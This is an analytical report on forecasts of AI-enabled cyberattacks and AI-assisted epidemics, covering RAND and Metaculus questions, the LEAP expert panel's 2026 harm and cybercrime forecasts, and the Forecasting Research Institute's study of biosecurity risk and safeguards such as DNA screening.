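Forecasters on a platform run by RAND, a US research organisation, considered a far smaller event that is specifically about AI and cyberattacks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and covered critical infrastructure in the G20 group of large economies. A "yes" required all of the following before 1 July 2026:

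- The attackers used AI in a substantial way, for example to find weaknesses, write deceptive messages or steer malware. A credible report that called the attack "AI-powered", or something similar, was enough.
- A G20 government, major security firm or comparable body attributed the attack to a state, or to a hacking group with at least suspected ties to one. The attribution had to carry reasonable confidence but did not have to be definitive.
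- The attack measurably disrupted infrastructure, such as electricity, water, hospitals or banking, in one of 19 listed countries. Examples of sufficient disruption included an outage of at least two hours, a forced shutdown or losses above $1 million.

The rules excluded espionage without disruption, shutdowns that defenders ordered as a precaution, attacks by criminals without state ties, and attacks on countries not on the list, such as Poland and Spain.

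Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as "no".

That outcome is evidence that publicly attributed attacks of this kind were not common in early 2026, but it is weak evidence about catastrophes. A loss of $1 million is a hundred-thousandth of the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used for their highest level of harm. The outcome also does not rule out that states were using AI in cyberattacks. The question's background text cites a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. A similar campaign during the question period would have met the conditions on AI and state involvement but not the one on disruption.

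The 4% was also the last figure before the question closed, when there was hardly any time left for a new attack, so it is not a forecast for the whole six months. Some forecasters may have thought the judges would count an earlier incident, while others may not have updated their answers. Forecasts from the beginning of the period are a better guide to how likely the crowd thought such an attack was over the full six months.

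### Questions on Metaculus and other platforms

Metaculus has hosted several questions about AI and cyberattacks. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, by the users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), has a damage threshold of $1 billion. Their *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property* has a lower threshold of $10 million. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) concerns attacks that use large language models (LLMs).

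The biological questions do not require AI to have played any part in the event. Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019) predates modern chatbots. Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected one* (2024) uses the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, only to set its deadline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) covers outbreaks of engineered diseases in people, animals or plants.

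| Event | Is AI use required? | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion infrastructure disaster, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | Yes | 84 | 0.5% at close; did not happen |
| Major cyberattack that uses LLMs in an important way before 2025 | Yes | 132 | 0.4% at close; did not happen |
| Theft of over $10 million of intellectual property, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | Yes | 63 | 5% in October 2024 |
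| Significant US blackout from a cyberattack on AI systems before 2028 | No, AI is the target | 45 | 11% in November 2025 |
| Synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030 | No | 160 | 25% in October 2025 |
| Engineered pandemic infects a billion people by five years after AGI | No | 54 | 3% in October 2025 |
| Engineered organism causes a human, animal or plant epidemic before 2030 (RAND) | No | Not stated | 7% around the end of 2025 |

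The forecasts in the first and fifth rows cover different kinds of events and time spans, so they don't show that forecasters consider biological attacks 50 times as likely as cyberattacks. The 25% is for an attack that infects 100 people, whether or not it kills anyone or involves AI, and forecasters gave that estimate more than four years before the deadline. The 0.5% is for an AI cyberattack that causes $1 billion of damage, and forecasters gave it when almost no time remained in the question period.

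The cyber questions also differ from one another. The blackout question concerns attacks on AI systems, which could happen without the attackers using AI. The question about LLMs had a much lower threshold than the one about a $1 billion disaster. One death, $10 million of damage, or the temporary failure of basic functions at a medical facility would have been enough, according to Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way before*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market.

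Other questions concern capabilities rather than harm. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* put the chance at 70% that AI would significantly help people with a high-school education to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats by 2030. An explicit statement from one of several named safety bodies would be enough to resolve the market as "yes", even if no one had attempted an attack, so the 70% is not an estimate of biological catastrophe.

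### How resolution rules lower a probability

Each extra condition lowers the probability of a "yes" or leaves it unchanged. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state-backed cyberattack disrupts infrastructure during the next six months, and a 60% chance that such an attack relies substantially on AI. Suppose also that investigators have a 50% chance of finding and reporting the AI use, and that a qualified body then has a 70% chance of naming the state in time. The probability of a "yes" is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 6%. A 6% forecast can therefore be consistent with an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) of an AI-enabled attack.

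Requiring attribution to a state also excludes attacks that would matter just as much to the victims. The background to Manifold's question about a $1 billion disaster describes the May 2021 ransomware attack that halted the Colonial Pipeline for several days and caused widespread fuel shortages in the eastern United States. The attackers, DarkSide, were a criminal group. A similar attack using AI would easily have met RAND's conditions on AI and disruption, but it would still have counted as a "no" unless someone linked the attackers to a state.

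Proving that AI was used is a separate problem, because investigators usually can't tell from malware whether a person or a model wrote it. They may need the attackers' computers or records from an AI company. RAND's rules made proof easier by accepting credible reports that used terms such as "AI-assisted", and AI-written phishing messages could qualify. As hackers come to use AI routinely, this condition will exclude fewer attacks. The two questions by dschwarz and will_aldred use the stricter phrase "widely attributed", which requires several observers to reach the same conclusion.

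Rules about duration and deadlines exclude both brief and slow-moving events. A 90-minute hospital outage would be too short for RAND's two-hour test, so it would count only if it met another criterion, such as the $1 million loss. Deadlines can matter more than duration. An attack in June 2026 would not have counted if investigators had identified the state behind it in August, after the deadline. Late identification is more likely to affect a six-month question than a ten-year one, because ten years gives investigators time to identify who was behind all but the latest attacks.

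After a biological event, investigators may be unable to establish even whether people caused the outbreak. For its question on engineered diseases, RAND required either two declarations from recognised sources or a credible admission by those responsible, and it excluded any new findings about the origins of COVID-19. In the 2022 tournament, a panel would instead estimate the probability that each outbreak with at least 1,000 deaths began in a laboratory, and a 30% probability would count as 0.3 of an event. Uncertain cases would therefore count in part, whereas a yes-or-no rule has to count them in full or ignore them. This method does not help to establish whether the people responsible had used AI, because a pathogen's genome might show signs of engineering without revealing whether its makers took advice from a chatbot.

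Strict resolution rules lower biological and cyber forecasts by different amounts. A security firm can often study an intrusion within weeks, but scientists may argue for years about the origin of an outbreak. If both questions required proof of AI help, the biological forecast could be lower simply because proof is harder to obtain.

### Few forecasters and distant dates

Crowd forecasts are useful partly because individual errors cancel out, but this requires a reasonably large crowd whose members do not all make the same mistake. Many of these questions have attracted only a few people. The Manifold market on CBRN threats had six traders. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), on whether OpenAI would rate one of its systems as a high CBRN risk before safeguards, had nine forecasters in July 2025. Their forecast was 40% (range 25% to 65%). In groups this small, one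 new participant or one changed mind can noticeably move the result. The forecast for an engineered pandemic after AGI fell from 5% in August 2025 to 3% in October, although the number of forecasters stayed at 54.

People choose which questions to answer, so a question about engineered pandemics may attract those who already worry about them. Adding participants would not correct that bias if they came from the same group. A platform's reputation for accuracy may also be based mostly on short-term questions with many forecasters. That record would be weak evidence of accuracy on a question with nine forecasters and a deadline years away.

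Distant deadlines weaken the rewards for accuracy. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 5%, and a trader believes it is 1%. The trader can pay 95 units for a share that returns 100 if nothing happens. The expected profit is about 4% over the decade, so the trader has little reason to correct the price. Scoring rules also offer little reward. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001. The score on one ordinary political question could easily outweigh that difference.

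Forecasters also learn less when results take decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that tournaments suit this subject poorly because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term events that indicate long-term outcomes are hard to find. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence of this effect. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, which Karger and colleagues see as consistent with people seeking evidence for what they already believe when there is less prospect of embarrassment.

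Platforms may also close before their questions resolve. RAND's platform has shut down, leaving a read-only archive, although its question on engineered diseases was due to run until January 2030.

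## The 2026 expert panel forecasts of AI-driven harm

Unlike the public platforms, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys several hundred people recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its ninth survey wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered potential harm from AI. The results include an overall probability of a serious AI-driven event, the ways forecasters thought it might happen, and a forecast of money lost to cybercrime. They do not include separate probabilities for a cyberattack or an AI-assisted epidemic.

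### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues launched LEAP in June 2025, and the surveys are due to continue until 2028. They looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. The original 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. There was no group of biosecurity or cybersecurity specialists, although some members may know those subjects well. The institute usually studies a particular risk in a separate project, for which it recruits people who know that risk in detail.

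About 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions as the experts, so the researchers can compare the medians of all three groups. Most of the public group took an active part in earlier studies, and the researchers weight the group's answers to match the US population. People who enjoy forecasting surveys may still think differently from people who avoid them, and weighting cannot correct for that.

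Respondents also explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words. When the answer is a quantity, such as a sum of money, respondents give a central value, a low value that they think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. This lets the researchers separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the first three waves, the two contributed almost equally to the spread of expert forecasts.

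Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in those waves. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more AI progress. The public usually expected less progress than the experts did. Differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant, so a panel with more economists and fewer computer scientists would probably have given similar answers. A panel with more virologists or network defenders might have answered differently.

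### An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage

The broadest harm question in Wave 9 was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than the AI specialists did. The order is reversed here, perhaps because the thresholds differ. A forecaster who starts from how often similar events have happened tends to give a low probability to the death of a tenth of humanity, which has no modern precedent. The same forecaster can give a high probability to an accident with 50 deaths, because such accidents are common and AI will control more of the machinery involved. The two studies also had different participants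 and were four years apart, so the comparison does not show that superforecasters have become more worried about AI.

The threshold for deaths is much lower than the one for money. If a death is valued at $10 million for comparison, 50 deaths come to $500 million, or 0.5% of $100 billion. Most events that qualify will therefore probably do so through deaths. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used the same $100 billion figure for its catastrophic level but required more than a million deaths.

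A cyberattack that kills nobody would meet the threshold only if it did almost five times as much damage as the total losses that cybercrime victims reported to the FBI in 2025. An attack on hospitals could meet it with 50 deaths, if investigators could show that those patients would otherwise have lived. A deliberate outbreak could also meet it with 50 deaths, long before it became the kind of epidemic that most biosecurity specialists worry about.

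Respondents also said when they would expect the event, assuming that it happens at all. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. If these answers refer to events before the end of 2050, they can be multiplied by the overall probabilities:

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 16% | 31% | 62% |
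| Superforecasters | about 18% | 35% | 70% |

The figures for 2031 and 2035 are approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of each person's own product.

The experts' forecasts fit an annual risk that starts slightly below 4% and then stays roughly level, so the early dates do not necessarily mean that the panel expects the danger to peak within the next decade. A steady risk of 4% a year, starting in June 2026, would give about 32% by the end of 2035 and 63% by the end of 2050, almost exactly the experts' figures. It would also give 20% by the end of 2031, a little more than the experts' 16%. Half of the probability falls before 2035 mainly because the question concerns the first such event, and any steady risk is likely to produce its first event early in a long period.

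### How forecasters thought it would happen

The causes that forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Forecasters named transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often still.

This ranking reflects how often forecasters mentioned each cause in their written reasons, and it does not give a probability for any cause. A cause with more mentions can easily have a lower average probability. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters name cyberattacks and each gives them a 5% chance of causing the event, while the other 20 name engineered pathogens and each gives them a 30% chance. If everyone gives zero to the cause they leave out, cyberattacks have four times as many mentions but an average probability of 4%, against 6% for pathogens.

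The low threshold also affects which causes come to mind. Someone explaining why 50 deaths are likely by 2050 will start with the most frequent kinds of accident and attack. They may not mention an AI-assisted epidemic, even if they believe it would be far worse than any cyberattack, because something else would probably kill 50 people first. The order in which people mention causes is therefore weak evidence about which risk is more likely to kill millions.

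Biological attacks are not listed separately. They would presumably fall under deliberate weaponization, in the lower tier, which might also include chemical weapons or a terrorist's armed drone. The top tier combines attacks with accidents. Better defence against hackers would not stop a faulty AI system from shutting down a power grid, but backup generators would limit the harm from a fault or an attack. The mentions therefore support spending on infrastructure resilience more clearly than they support prioritizing cyber defence over biological defence.

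### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 also asked about a global catastrophe, defined much as in the 2022 tournament: the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Respondents gave conditional forecasts for two levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe:

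| Date | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | about 12 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute sums this up as a fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates but not 2030. The 2030 figures probably differ because the scenarios specify AI progress only up to that year. Until then, AI in the slow scenario remains an assistant and has little opportunity to kill hundreds of millions of people. After 2030, it may improve quickly in either scenario. The forecasts fit this explanation. In the slow scenario, they imply a risk of about 0.02% a year before 2030 and 0.05% a year over the following two decades. In the rapid scenario, they imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards.

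Rapid progress may not cause all of the increase, because a world that reaches such powerful AI by 2030 may also have fiercer competition between companies or states. The institute claims only that the scenarios let it "partially" identify the additional risk from rapid progress.

The panel did not consider the rapid scenario the most likely future. In LEAP's first wave, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one. These are predicted vote shares, so they cannot be used as weights to combine the two columns. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the eighth wave the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical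 occupation, at no more than five times the cost. An expert who expects this only around 2050 must consider the rapid scenario unlikely by 2030, since that scenario also covers physical tasks.

The panel may underestimate the speed of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached that score on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. If the experts are also underestimating progress in AI generally, the rapid-progress column deserves more weight than they would give it.

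Respondents also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for an AI-related one. The institute calculated AI's share of the total probability for each respondent. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

Respondents disagreed about what makes a catastrophe AI-related. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. Under the first view, almost any engineered epidemic late in the century would count as AI-related, since its makers would probably have used AI somewhere in their work, whereas under the second it would count only if AI made an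 important difference. The institute's descriptions allow both readings, as they call the event "AI-related" in one place and "directly caused by AI" in another. If a terrorist released a virus after taking advice from a chatbot, the attack would clearly be AI-related but only arguably directly caused by AI.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and lead to protective rules before harm reached that scale. The panel's forecasts are consistent with this, since experts gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage and at most a 5% chance of a global catastrophe by the same date. But an infrastructure failure would not warn people about an engineered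 epidemic, which might come without any earlier sign.

The argument about warnings also depends on governments acting on them. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 safety concerns would lead the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union to restrict an AI system's first public release. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They saw the EU's new enforcement powers, due in August 2026, as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a later restriction thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

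On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Losses from cybercrime

The wave's only question about cyber harm alone concerned the yearly losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert made these forecasts:

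| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Under rapid progress, experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031.

Even the rapid-progress forecast implies that losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, while the median forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year until 2031 under slow progress and 22% under rapid progress. If losses kept growing at their recent pace, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, close to the level that experts gave a one-in-four chance of exceeding in the rapid scenario. Three years is a short period for judging a trend, and growth often slows as a total gets larger. Still, the experts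 seem to have either expected defences to improve or thought the recent surge was partly temporary.

The forecasts for 2026 are harder to explain, because the experts put losses almost a quarter higher under rapid progress even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and the year was nearly half over when they answered. Some may have reasoned that if AI is to advance so far by 2030, it must already be advancing faster than it appears. Others may have felt that they should give clearly different numbers for the two scenarios. If so, part of the 52% gap for 2031 may also come from how the question presented the scenarios.

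Many respondents expected deception to be a main cause of future losses, citing deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people), automated selection of victims, and messages tailored to individuals. Forecasters who gave high estimates argued that AI favours attackers, because defenders have to protect old computer systems and people remain easy to fool.

These arguments concern fraud more than sabotage. An FBI total of $70 billion could consist of many thefts from individuals and companies, none of them catastrophic. The total could also rise because more victims report their losses. A successful attack on a power grid might do enormous damage but add little to the total if the affected companies reported their losses elsewhere or not at all. The forecast therefore indicates how much everyday cybercrime is likely to grow, but it is a poor guide to the chance of a cyber disaster.

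The 2026 total in the FBI series will show whether the experts were roughly right about the first year of their forecasts. Wave 9 had no comparable biological forecast, and there is no yearly count of losses from AI-assisted biological attacks on which to base one.

### Other waves of the panel

An earlier wave dealt with security and geopolitics. The order of the institute's survey list suggests that this was Wave 5, published on 23 February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses one question from Wave 5, about when AI would beat the best human forecasters on a test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The piece gives no figures on cyber or biological attacks.

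Good Judgment objected that the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" in a blog post but left out the full report's caveat that many of those who chose an early date thought the test favoured AI and a win would mean little. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its quotations from the report support the complaint. The same problem could affect the harm forecasts, because two people who both answer 62% may have quite different events in mind.

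The institute first repeated a question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, nine months after originally asking it. Respondents rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, while the public's hardly changed. Repeating the Wave 9 questions could likewise show whether a serious incident, or a long period without one, had changed the panel's estimates of harm.

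Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. Its published highlights include a question about infectious disease but none about attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Many respondents doubted new treatments from AI would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty.

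The two waves allow a rough comparison of harm and benefit. The probability of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 is four percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. A catastrophe at the threshold would kill about 800 million people, so the difference amounts to 32 million expected deaths. At the rate forecast for 2050, the reduction in deaths from the three diseases would take nearly 30 years to save as many lives. The calculation leaves out AI's other medical benefits and any catastrophe that falls short of the threshold or far exceeds it.

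## Expert forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

LEAP's ninth wave had no separate forecast for epidemics, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, had already studied them in a smaller project. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents gave a baseline risk, then new estimates for thirteen hypothetical advances in AI, and finally estimates that assumed safeguards. The institute published the results in July 2025.

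### The panel and the event

The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a US research network), people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the 46 experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory biology. Nearly four in five had a doctorate. The generalists were superforecasters.

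Most respondents thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, although a model had done so by April 2025. Conditional questions reduce the effect of such mistakes, because respondents assume a stated AI capability and estimate only what would follow.

The phrase "human-caused" probably covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Parry, Bridget Williams and colleagues counted both accidental and intentional releases in a nearly identical question for a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Williams was also the first author of the 2025 study. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also counted both kinds of release in its question on engineered diseases.

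If accidents count, part of the baseline does not involve terrorists or hostile states. Earlier studies provide little evidence of how large that part is. Williams reports that both superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament expected less than one laboratory escape with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050. In the Delphi study behind *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, experts tended to be more concerned about accidental than deliberate release of a natural pathogen. Concern may reflect severity as well as probability, so they did not necessarily think accidents were more likely.

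The distinction between accidents and attacks matters for policy because AI could affect them differently. A chatbot that coaches a terrorist raises the risk of an attack. One that helps a legitimate laboratory might prevent mistakes, or it might lead to more experiments and thus more opportunities for a leak. Refusing suspicious requests would do little to prevent such a leak, because the laboratory has good reasons for its work.

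### The hypothetical AI results

For each capability, respondents imagined that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had produced a stated result. They then estimated the risk of an epidemic in 2028. These are the median expert's estimates for the main scenarios:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
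| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

A 0.3% annual risk means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and a 1.5% risk means about one every 67 years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and that the generalists' results resembled the experts'.

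The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It was meant to test practical knowledge that people usually gain in the laboratory and cannot look up online. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. After review, editing and trials with non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 of them with an image. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* cites an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists with internet access answering questions in their own specialities. The forecasting study used a higher standard, the performance of the best of five teams of virologists.

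A model that passes can identify why an experiment failed and suggest a fix. The test does not measure whether a novice could follow the advice, obtain the materials or avoid the police. Respondents had to judge how far success on written questions would translate into successful attacks.

It is therefore surprising that the test result led to a slightly higher estimate (1.5%) than the influenza scenario (1.25%), in which AI has already enabled half of a group of non-experts to make a living virus. With a panel of 46, the difference may be due to chance. Respondents may also have taken the test result as a sign that AI would help trained biologists, who could do more with the advice than novices could. Or they may have raised their estimates by roughly the same amount for any alarming result, without weighing how dangerous each one was. If so, the study provides stronger evidence that experts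 expect capable AI to raise the risk than it does about which capabilities would raise it most.

### Agreement and disagreement

Experts and generalists gave similar answers here, whereas in the 2022 tournament specialists and superforecasters differed greatly on the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. Those two groups were much closer on the risk of a pathogen killing 1% of humanity, so the lower threshold here may explain some of the agreement. The tournament also surveyed different specialists.

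People within each group may disagree widely even when the groups' medians are similar. The institute's chart shows 95% confidence intervals for the medians, which can be narrow even if individual answers are far apart. The later survey by Parry and colleagues gives an idea of the spread. Its 77 respondents also had a median baseline of 0.3% for 2028, but a quarter answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. Answers in the top quarter were therefore at least 200 times those in the bottom quarter, a much larger difference than the fivefold rise that made the 2025 study well known.

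### The effect of safeguards

For the safeguard questions, respondents considered two kinds of protection, assuming that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus.

The first required the most advanced models to stay proprietary and be protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. These conditions belong together because anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can alter the model to remove its refusals. But because the two were combined, the answers can't be used to estimate how much jailbreak protection would achieve while equally capable models were available for download.

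The second was a legal requirement in major economies that sellers of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids screen their customers and orders. A company would compare an ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the buyer was. This could stop someone who had learned the laboratory methods from a chatbot but still needed to buy the genetic material.

With both protections, the median estimate in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, and the estimate in the 10% scenario also returned close to the baseline. This main result is for both measures together and doesn't show how much each would reduce the risk alone. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% could come from two measures that each independently removed 43% of the risk, or from one that removed 68% and another that did nothing. A government that can afford only one measure would need the separate estimates.

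The fall removes about nine-tenths of the increase above the baseline, but safeguards may remove a smaller share of AI's contribution, because DNA screening would also stop some attackers who never used AI. The risk with screening but without the AI capability might therefore be below 0.3%. If it were 0.2%, for example, AI would still double the risk with both safeguards in place.

The 0.4% in the study's Forecasting Research Institute abstract comes from the influenza scenario and should be compared with 1.25%. The abstract mentions 1.5% earlier, which may give the impression that safeguards would reduce 1.5% to 0.4%.

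### Conditional and causal estimates

The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is not an estimate of the effect of AI. Let *E* be the epidemic in 2028 and *T* the result on the virology test in early 2026. Forecasters estimated P(*E* | *T*), the probability of the epidemic given that the result occurs. A causal estimate would be P(*E* | do(*T*)), where "do" means that someone brings about the result without changing anything else that existed beforehand. The two differ whenever *T* is also evidence about other things that affect the risk.

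Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that biotechnology advances quickly and an 80% chance that it advances slowly. The risk of an epidemic is 0.7% in the fast case, because more laboratories can then make viruses, and 0.2% in the slow case, so the overall risk is 0.3%. Suppose also that AI has an 80% chance of passing the test in the fast case, where there are more biological data for training, and a 10% chance in the slow case. Finally, suppose that AI never helps an attacker.

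Out of 100 such cases, AI would pass in 24, and 16 of those would be fast. The risk given a pass would be (16 × 0.7% + 8 × 0.2%) / 24, or about 0.53%. This is nearly double the baseline, even though AI has caused none of the risk.

The experts presumably expected AI to help attackers, so some of the increase in risk they forecast is causal. But part of that effect may come from abilities other than virology. A model that can outperform virologists is probably also better at planning, designing pathogens and finding suppliers. Early success on the test would also suggest that AI was progressing quickly, which would make models in 2028 more capable still. A company that removed only virology from its model's training data should therefore not expect the whole increase to disappear.

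Respondents may also have expected an alarming test result to make governments and companies act before 2028. In that case, 1.5% would be too low an estimate of the risk without such action.

The baseline needs similar care, because it is not the risk in a world without the AI result. It is an overall probability, so it should already include the chance that the result occurs:

P(E) = P(T) × P(E | T) + P(not T) × P(E | not T)

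An expert who gives the two median answers, 0.3% for *E* and 1.5% for *E* given *T*, can consistently give *T* at most a 20% chance, because any higher figure would push the first term of the equation above 0.3%. If she gives *T* a 10% chance, the equation implies a risk of about 0.17% without the result. The risk with the result is then nine times the risk without it and five times her 0.3% baseline.

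Perrigo (2025), in *Time*'s *In the Loop* column, presented the comparison as a change over time, writing that recent AI developments could mean human-caused pandemics were "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The word "could" hedges the claim, but both figures are forecasts for 2028. The experts did not estimate the risk for the previous year or say that the test result had occurred. Perrigo's claim combines their conditional answer with the later discovery that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed the test.

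This is a reasonable inference if the experts learn only the test result and stand by their earlier answers. But they might also conclude that the test was easier than they had thought, or that passing it is weak evidence about real attacks. Parry and colleagues began their later survey after August 2025, months after o3's result, yet their respondents' median for 2028 was still 0.3%. If the respondents had accepted both the test result and the 2025 panel's conditional forecast, the median should have been closer to 1.5%. However, they were not the same people as the panel, and some may not have known about o3. Their question also counted outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion, which should if anything have raised their answers.

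### Criticisms and replies

Forecasters have little data for estimating events this rare. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of a century without such an epidemic would be 74%. If it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 22%. Even a century with no known case would therefore be only modest evidence for the lower figure. The record is also disputed, because nobody has settled whether COVID-19 came from animals or escaped from a laboratory. Forecasters who believe it escaped have a recent example far above the threshold, and the others may have none.

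A *Time* article on the study, reposted by Wish Pittsburgh, makes the same point about rare events and adds that the respondents misjudged the pace of AI progress. The researchers reply that the results as a whole are worrying even if the exact numbers are unreliable. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, told the magazine that near-term AI capabilities could "meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic". This weaker claim has better support because it depends only on the direction of the change being right. But deciding how much to spend on safeguards requires at least a rough idea of the size of the risk.

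*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024 as the survey began, argues that the available studies did not support popular fears about AI and biology, and that theories of how AI would increase the risk are uncertain. The paper's assessment of existing models is compatible with the experts' forecasts, which concern capabilities that most respondents thought were years away. But if the path from a capability to an attack is poorly understood, the experts relied heavily on personal judgement for the very estimates that are meant to inform policy.

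The choice of experts may also have affected the answers. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or work on the subject at think tanks, are likely to take the danger more seriously than most biologists do. They also read the same papers and hear the same talks, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If many of them overestimate how often a novice could turn good written advice into a working virus, their agreement would make the median seem more reliable than it is, and the confidence interval would not reflect this error.

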